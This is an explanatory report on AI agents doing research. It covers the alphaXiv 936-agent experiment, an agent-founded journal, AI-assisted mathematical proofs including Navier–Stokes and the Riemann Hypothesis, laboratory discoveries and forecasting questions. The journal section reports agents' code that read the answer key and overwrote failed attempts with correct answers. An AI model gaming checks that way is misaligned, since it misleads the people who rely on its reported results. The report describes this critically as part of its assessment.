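Even the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did not have to choose a question, so the experiment leaves open whether an agent would pick one worth spending six days on. The agents' failures were in judgement during a project.

### What 936 agents chose to study

The alphaXiv experiment of August to November 2026 gave agents more freedom. The organisers' report, *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, appeared on 19 November, according to a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*). The report has not been peer reviewed.

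People at the 35 laboratories chose the models, broad topics and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments, and one agent usually led each of the 936 studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) adds that the operators were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. However, *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (Báo Mới, 2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own involvement and nobody has fully verified their accounts.

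The AI judges were two of Google's Gemini models, which read only the text. They rated the agents' papers above human preprints for rigour and slightly below them for novelty. They also scored the agents' papers 2.08 points out of 10 higher than the human preprints for matching claims to evidence, and 0.30 lower for significance.

The agents' overall advantage in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The advantage thus seems to depend more on how one laboratory organised its agents than on a general ability of LLMs.

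A separate comparison found a much larger gap in novelty. It covered the agents' most popular subject, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Only 20% of the agents' 125 main studies on it introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting. Among 166 human papers on the same subject, the share was 90% according to Maier, or 89% according to Times Higher Education. Of the human papers, 76% proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. The agents mostly just diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

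This comparison is less fair to the agents than it looks. Leading conferences, whose reviewers look for new contributions, had accepted all 166 human papers, while no conference had selected the agents' studies. Human authors also have a strong incentive to present their work as a new method. The alphaXiv agents received as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, and only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis. Including rejected and abandoned human projects would probably lower the 90% considerably.

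The small novelty gap in the Gemini ratings, however, could be an underestimate. Unlike Gupta and Pruthi's experts, the judges did not check the literature for each paper's sources, and LLM reviewers sometimes favour LLM-written papers. Neither comparison measures the true difference well, but it probably lies between their two results.

### The Journal of Agent Research

One laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research* in the final week of the experiment. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Its regular referees were evidently much less reliable than the checks that ran the code.

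In a test Maier describes, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts (69%). But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%), because those versions openly disclosed the limitation. The referees were barely better than chance at telling faulty papers from corrected ones.

Reading the code worked far better. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the agent acting as editor examined the programs behind three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. In response, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

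A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those they had called minor did so in 24 of 120 (20%). The referees could find real problems but often misjudged their importance, much as the agents on the NeurIPS questions had with the reviews they received.

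Another error in both experiments was to treat a failure to find something as proof that it did not exist. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none. The TabPFN agent concluded from a few failures that no solution was possible. Better code would not correct this error, because it lies in what the agent infers from a result.

### A lasting limit or a result of the set-up?

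One reading of this evidence is that LLM-based agents will remain weak at choosing questions and judging results. LLMs learn from existing text, which favours familiar ideas. Developers can then improve them on tasks with checkable answers, but have no equally reliable way to check whether a research question is good. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a trial with earlier models in which three of four research ideas failed, and lists bias towards training data and a lack of scientific taste among the recurring problems. The alphaXiv organisers expect stronger models to make fewer coding errors, but conclude, as quoted in Times Higher Education, that "formulating original scientific questions" still depends on human researchers.

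The other reading is that prompts, budgets and the current generation of models are responsible. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose its own questions. Its topics changed markedly over 13 trial runs as Fujimura reworded the short passage that named the research area. The alphaXiv agents also had limited resources. Most of their experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which favours small diagnostic studies over new methods that need expensive training.

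Agents have also chosen and answered a research question in at least one physical laboratory, according to *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026). They worked out the smallest number of calibration settings needed to predict how a quantum system responds to a family of microwave pulses, then tested the prediction by experiment. The agents could criticise each other's work and stop an investigation. One success does not show how often agents succeed, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can only vary existing benchmarks.

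Prompts and budgets explain the agents' choice of topics better than they explain what agents do after a setback. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for longer, gave them a larger budget than they used, and had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, try to improve the supporting program, but the agents still abandoned good ideas too early. Pilot runs without the additional reasoning produced worse papers, so the weakness depends at least partly on the model. None of these studies ran the same test on several generations of models, so they don't show whether the weakness will last.

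Repeating shadow evaluations with each new generation of models would test this directly. If the agents' engineering kept improving while their judgement stayed poor, that would be evidence of a lasting limit. *rTaste* (2026) uses a related design that could also be repeated. In it, six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, propose experiments that build on seven papers. The papers were all at most about two months old, so the models could find little follow-up work to copy.

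Researchers could test the effect of prompts and budgets by varying them while keeping the model fixed, and having experts search for the sources of each idea without knowing which set-up produced it. If a better set-up doubled the share of original studies from 20% to 40%, about 80 studies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A human control group would also help. If people given the same small models, budgets and credit for negative results also introduced something new in only a fifth of their studies, the agents' low share would reflect the experiment's rules more than the agents' ability.

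Much also depends on whether LLMs can learn to recognise good research. If they can, developers could use their verdicts as a score and train agents on open-ended work much as they do on coding. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. This was correct because both papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Giving the reviewer a mix of the original authors' papers and the agents' would show whether it can tell them apart.

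## Have AI systems made discoveries that hold up outside peer review?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and a laboratory can test whether a drug affects a cell, without a submitted paper. Mathematics also avoids much of the difficulty that agents had with open-ended machine-learning research, because people have already posed the questions and a proof either works or fails. In 2026, AI systems produced or helped produce hundreds of mathematical results, including solutions to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The evidence from biology is thinner and more disputed.

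### Four tests of a discovery

People who disagree about whether an AI system has discovered something often mean different things by the word. They may require any of the following:

- The result is true, and nobody had established it before.
- A proof checker or an experiment has verified it.
- Specialists consider it important.
- No human supplied the key step.

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were useful, but they weren't new. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, replied that he marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed.

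The last test is the hardest to apply because every researcher builds on other people's work, and nobody discounts a human proof for using a published method. A reasonable version of the test is whether the system reached the result from public knowledge, without anyone's unpublished ideas or advice on which approach to take.

### What a formal proof settles

Most of the recent mathematical claims rely on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Human reviewers, by contrast, may skim a tedious passage or trust a famous author. This makes Lean well suited to checking proofs written by LLMs, which can write a convincing argument that contains a false step.

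Lean's kernel cannot check whether the statement in the file is the one mathematicians care about. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone forgot to exclude zero, Lean would accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a valid disproof of the statement in the file. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Someone could also cheat by adding the desired result as an extra axiom, so checkers look at which axioms a proof uses.

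A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten proofs that OpenAI released in August. It may not explain much either. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could simply cite, because Lean's library lacked it.

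### Navier–Stokes under the four tests

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The Millennium problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a case in which it can. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. This answers the problem because the official wording accepts a counterexample with a smooth force. It doesn't settle whether a fluid could do the same with no outside force.

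OpenAI's staff guided the agents a fair amount. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's Codex tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

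The agents also had a good human strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or layers, into one that blows up. Combining the layers produced a force that was not smooth, so their result did not solve the Millennium problem. The AI system's main advance was apparently making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

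| Test | Does the Navier–Stokes result pass? |
|---|---|
| True and new | Yes, for a fluid with a smooth outside force |
| Verified | Yes for the Lean proof; the written paper is a separate matter |
| Important to specialists | Yes; the question had been open for about 90 years |
| No human supplied the key step | Yes, if the key step was making the force smooth; no, if it was the method of layers |

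There is also a dispute about unpublished work. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced solutions to several closely related problems. They had used various AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours about their work prompted its own effort. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from their work.

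According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. Outsiders would need the training data and the agents' logs to check these claims.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem, but the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's argument.

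OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### Erdős problems with the failures counted

Companies choose which successes to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study, and they built a benchmark that counts every failure. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

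In this benchmark, each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each problem's fixed Lean statement, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has a library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022 but no internet access. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement using permitted axioms. No one steers the model during the attempt, so the benchmark is also a good test of whether the model can work without human ideas.

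Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
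|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

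The successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 in total, but Epoch spent more than $220,000, so at least 97% of the money went on failed attempts. Most of the other 63 problems were attempted two to five times each without success. Announcing only a $218 disproof would be accurate but very misleading about the typical cost. However, requiring a Lean proof makes the task harder, and Astra may have produced ideas that it could not formalise within the budget.

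By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. The total is well above the earlier five, but it combines different solvers with unknown budgets, so it isn't a benchmark score.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

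Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000 attempted. This is a remarkable number of open problems, though the model did not fully solve most of the problems it attempted.

About 156 of the 372 results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs, but at the time nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results depend on experts reading the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, Retraction Watch reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The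 company also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but experts had barely started reading it.

Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The proof may still be correct, but other mathematicians can't do much with an argument they can't follow.

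The best-understood result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The points where the function equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a weaker claim, that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8.

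If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in the estimate grows no faster than about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. For primes up to 10¹⁶, the full hypothesis corresponds to an error of around 10⁸, and the 7/8 result to one of around 10¹⁴. The 7/8 limit is much weaker, but nobody had previously proved a limit for any θ below 1.

Number theorists have worked through the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and are enthusiastic about it. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", referring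 to one of the highest honours in mathematics.

How much humans contributed is less clear. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the zeta result was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure and that people edited the write-up for readability.

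Later in October, OpenAI claimed a partial result on another Millennium problem, this one on Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until others can examine the proof, there is little reason to count the result as a discovery.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Instead of an ordinary paper, he published a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines. The Lean proof was too long for any panel of reviewers to read in full, but volunteers verified it within a day.

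Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked the proof. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof could be wrong only if all these programs missed the same error.

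The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. These rules guard against accepting a hand-checked proof too quickly, but in this case they mostly give mathematicians time to understand a result whose truth is no longer in serious doubt.

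Everyone agrees that the hypothesis is important, but Understanding AI describes the proof as too long, broad and rough for anyone to know yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages.

His account also suggests a collaboration. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This implies that the two were closer to equals earlier on, but doesn't show which of them found the decisive ideas. Alpöge is a professional number theorist, so someone without his expertise might not have been able to do the same with Claude.

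The proof also confirms that OpenAI's 7/8 result is true, since the full hypothesis implies it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's argument is correct. Mathematicians are still checking a possible rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier.

### Hypotheses tested in a laboratory

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. An experiment can support a hypothesis without proving it. People also usually have to run the experiment, so it is harder to separate the AI system's contribution from theirs.

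On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But according to the *New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen said that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic said only that Claude had helped. But if the group is right, Claude started with the unpublished results of people who already knew a lot about the system. The enzyme system could be new to science without being Claude's discovery. Claude may still have contributed an important interpretation, but showing what it added would require the full conversations and the group's dated records.

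Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, has a clearer division of labour. A scientist describes a research goal, and a group of LLM agents proposes and criticises hypotheses, then ranks them in a tournament. In one test, scientists asked it for existing drugs or other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Human experts chose among the suggestions, and laboratory staff tested the chosen compounds on leukaemia cells. Several suppressed the cells, including KIRA6, which had not previously been linked to the disease. This verifies an effect in a dish, but many compounds that kill cancer cells there never become treatments.

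In another test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system why certain pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria are found in so many species. The team's unpublished experiments had already shown that these pieces of DNA can use tails from many different viruses to enter new hosts. The system ranked this explanation first after two days, while the team's work had taken years.

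The experiment shows that the system could reach a correct, unpublished answer. It was not a new discovery, though, because the team already knew the answer when Penadés chose the question. The system also had access to the team's 2023 paper on how such DNA takes viral tails. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

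FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, used its system Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin drew on the literature to propose helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and it suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. It eventually identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan, which increased waste clearance in cultured cells.

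FutureHouse says that Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses. That covers more of the research process than the co-scientist did, although people chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Only clinical trials can show whether ripasudil helps patients. Researchers were already studying drugs of the same class for other eye diseases, so Robin's suggestion was more a sensible new use of known biology than a surprise.

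### The optimists' case

The AI Scientist's developers accept that the system's papers are flawed but argue that people should judge the technology by where it is heading. Yamada and colleagues write that once a machine-learning method begins to work, it often becomes surprisingly good within a few years and can surpass humans. They expect the improvement to come from better models and techniques and more computing power. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, told Scientific American that he expected "a lot of slop and garbage" at first, but that AI systems would eventually do science far better than people.

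In October 2025, OpenAI's staff mistook ten mathematical solutions found in a literature search for new ones. Thirteen months later, an AI model had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Bloom's list is a more careful measure because he chose its 68 problems before the 17 solutions appeared.

However, progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to the rest of science. A model can try thousands of arguments and discard those that Lean rejects, while a biologist may wait weeks for one ambiguous result. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Yamada and colleagues also note that some weaknesses, such as confident errors, have been hard to fix, and that it is unclear whether AI systems can make great conceptual leaps.

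### The sceptics' objections

One objection is that companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI's ten results from August all came with Lean proofs, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems the model had tried. OpenAI's Noam Brown had acknowledged that it failed on other major problems, without saying how many. eWeek called for testing on a set of open problems chosen in advance and counting every failure.

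Epoch's benchmark now does this, and OpenAI disclosed the approximate number of problems behind its October release. Both show that most attempts still fail. But selective reporting casts much less doubt on a proof than on an experiment. If someone tries 4,000 drugs, a few will appear to work by luck, whereas a correct proof is correct however many attempts failed before it. The failures still matter for judging how capable a system is.

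Another objection is that people may have guided the AI in ways outsiders can't see. The Navier–Stokes effort involved a good deal of human guidance, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people prepared the August manuscripts together with the model. Sutherland's doubts about the October results are reasonable for the same reason. These doubts don't apply to Epoch's runs, in which Astra worked alone under published rules. Those runs show that an AI system can solve some significant open problems without mathematical help, once a person has chosen and stated the problem.

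A third objection is that AI systems only recombine what people already know. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, said The AI Scientist's approach was "without any real novelty", and she expects the future to be people working with agents. Even admirers of the 7/8 proof agree that it introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof drew in part on techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

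Recombining known ideas can still be a discovery. The ideas in the 7/8 proof were available to every number theorist, but nobody had put them together. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The October proof seems to contain a new connection. Mathematicians will know whether Alpöge's proof contains a new type of mathematics only after they have understood it.

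More than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Mathematicians often value a proof for the methods it gives them as much as for the answer. The 7/8 result proves less than the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but it does better by that standard because experts can already explain how it works.

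## What did forecasters predict, and how have their questions fared?

The mathematical results of 2026 came years earlier than one group of forecasters expected. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a question about the Millennium Prize Problems on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' estimates into a single forecast. By January 2025, 14 people had answered it, and the median date was December 2033. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026.

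That result doesn't settle the question, which requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. OpenAI's staff guided its agents, Alpöge worked alongside Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis, and neither proof appeared in a journal. A forecaster who correctly expected AI to solve such a problem by 2026 could wait years for the question to resolve. Questions about AI-written papers depend just as heavily on their resolution criteria, the written rules for settling them.

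### What Metaculus users expect

The oldest of these questions is Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022), which opened two years before Sakana AI released The AI Scientist. It asks when "an AI-written paper" will appear in "a top 50 scientific journal", according to Scimago's citation-based rankings.

Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about authorship in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* requires publication at "NeurIPS, ICML, or ICLR" by the start of 2028.

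| Date of forecast | AI-written paper in a top-50 journal: median | Same question: middle half of the forecast | Program as an author in the *Annals*: median | AI as an author at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | June 2029 | March 2026 to June 2034 | May 2030 | – |
| August–September 2025 | September 2028 | December 2025 to June 2033 | November 2029 | 80% |
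| October–November 2025 | September 2028 | April 2026 to June 2033 | – | 72% |
| June 2026 | November 2027 | August 2026 to May 2030 | December 2028 | 63% |

In January 2025, Metaculus users expected an AI-written paper to appear in a leading journal around mid-2029. By June 2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* had moved earlier, to about November 2027. About half of that change came after November 2025, when the median was still September 2028. Forecasters evidently came to expect faster progress, because without new information the median would have stayed where it was or moved later as time passed without such a paper.

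The forecast is rough because only 22 or 23 people contributed to it. In June 2026 they also gave a 25% chance that the paper would appear by 1 August, which seems far too high because no publicly known paper was close to publication in such a journal. Some users may not have updated forecasts they made years earlier.

About 30 forecasters answered the *Annals* question, and their median date moved 16 months earlier over the same period. All these forecasts predate the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. In January 2025 the forecasters gave a 9% chance that no program would be an author of an *Annals* paper before 2100. They probably had the journal's policy in mind at least as much as the limits of AI.

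For the conference question, 118 people had made forecasts by June 2026, and the probability had fallen. It was 80% on Metaculus in September 2025 and 72% on Metaculus in October, before reaching 63%. This looks like growing doubt, but the shorter time left before the deadline can explain nearly all of the drop. In September 2025 about 27.5 months remained. If the chance of a Yes is the same every month, 80% over 27.5 months is equivalent to

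1 − 0.2^(18.5/27.5) ≈ 66%

over the 18.5 months that remained in June 2026. The forecasters may therefore have changed their minds very little.

### How the wording treats The AI Scientist and Zochi

"AI-written", "AI as an author" and "without human help" are different conditions, and a paper can meet one but fail another. Some markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, define such conditions in detail.

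Manifold's *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written* requires an AI to have written more than 90% of the paper. Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* covers articles in 26 philosophy journals and forbids any human help with content, research or prose, including suggesting a topic. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027* requires judges to decide whether a person's whole contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions.

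The table applies these conditions to the two best-known cases from 2025, leaving aside each question's deadline and list of venues:

| Condition | The AI Scientist's workshop manuscript | Zochi's *Tempest* |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote more than 90% of it | Yes | Probably; people drew the figures and corrected small errors |
| It lists an AI as an author | No; the workshop bars AI authors | No; Intology's staff are the authors |
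| No human help, even with the topic | No; people set the topic and selected the outputs | No; people set the research area and checked the results |
| Fewer than ten short human instructions | Possibly; it depends on how the judges treat the selection | Unclear; people reviewed the paper several times and wrote the rebuttal |
| A venue accepted it | No; the team withdrew it before a final decision | Yes, according to Intology |

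Neither paper would resolve any of the three Metaculus questions about papers. Neither was a journal article. The AI Scientist's manuscript was submitted to a workshop but not published there. *Tempest* appeared at ACL, which is not one of the three named conferences, and it would have failed the authorship condition even if it had appeared at one of them.

Unusually, the philosophy market still counts an acceptance if the journal rejects the paper, or the authors withdraw it, after the journal learns that an AI wrote it. The AI Scientist's case is similar, but the workshop's organisers never made the final decision that the rule requires. The rules also require that neither the reviewers nor the editor know that the paper came from an AI, so an experiment with the organisers' consent, like Sakana AI's, would not count. People may amend a paper to satisfy reviewers, which would have allowed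 part of Intology's work on *Tempest*. In June 2025 traders put the chance of a Yes resolution at 45%.

The market on autonomous research allows more human selection. People may approve or reject work at natural checkpoints and redirect the agent slightly, but they may not debug alongside it or redesign the experiments. Three judges will apply this test to the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026, and at least ten must pass for the market to resolve yes. The probability was 11% in March 2026. A single paper like The AI Scientist's could pass without affecting the result much, because the market is about how leading researchers usually work.

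An author credit can go to an AI system that did little of the research. A preprint about ChatGPT's performance on the US medical licensing exam listed ChatGPT as an author, and *PLOS Digital Health* later published the study. A Manifold user suggested that this should resolve the 90% market. Another asked whether ChatGPT had really written that much of the paper.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4* is meant to avoid this problem. Traders forecast how long it will take, after a single model reaches certain benchmark scores, for an AI to be first or joint first author of a published mathematics paper. An AI also qualifies if it is credited with significant contributions to both the proof and the choice of what to prove. The market's creator wanted evidence of a mathematician's work, not a proof assistant's. Under this rule, Claude's work on the Riemann Hypothesis would probably fall short even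 if a journal published it, because Claude didn't choose the problem, which Riemann posed in 1859.

### Rules on authors and disclosure

Most venues, including ICLR, the ICBINB workshop and TMLR, require human authors, usually for accountability. In the comments on Manifold's *Will a paper solely authored by an AI research agent receive* (2024), a trader quoted the publisher Springer's policy that LLMs do not meet its authorship criteria because they cannot be accountable for the work. The market would resolve YES only if an AI was the sole author of a journal paper with at least 100 citations by the end of 2025. Its probability was 5% by October of that year.

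A ban on AI authors doesn't prevent a person from signing a paper that an AI wrote. Disclosure rules and bans on fully AI-written papers do cover that case. Yanan Sui, the ICLR workshop chair, told Scientific American that authors who use AI must state clearly how they used it, but that journals and conferences usually can't detect AI contributions reliably. These rules therefore mainly affect people who are honest about using AI.

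NeurIPS tried to enforce a stricter rule in 2026 for position papers, which argue for a point of view and do not have to report experiments. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write the text, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram's detector, which estimated what share of each paper's passages an AI had written. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review:

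- 77 had scores of at least 90%.
- 79 had scores of at least 80%, along with other grounds for suspicion, such as an author who had submitted several solo papers.
- 22 had scores of at least 50%, and their authors had said that they used no AI or had left the question unanswered.

Another 123 papers (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90% without other grounds for suspicion. Their authors had until 15 June to show, with earlier drafts, that AI had not added substantive content. The chairs expect this kind of audit trail to become standard.

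The chairs chose these thresholds to avoid false accusations, so some AI-written papers could escape detection. They ran two small tests of the detector. In the first, only seven of ten position papers generated by ChatGPT scored at least 90% with the settings used for enforcement, though all ten scored at least 70%. In the second, which used short passages from ten older papers, the detector flagged none of the permitted kinds of editing.

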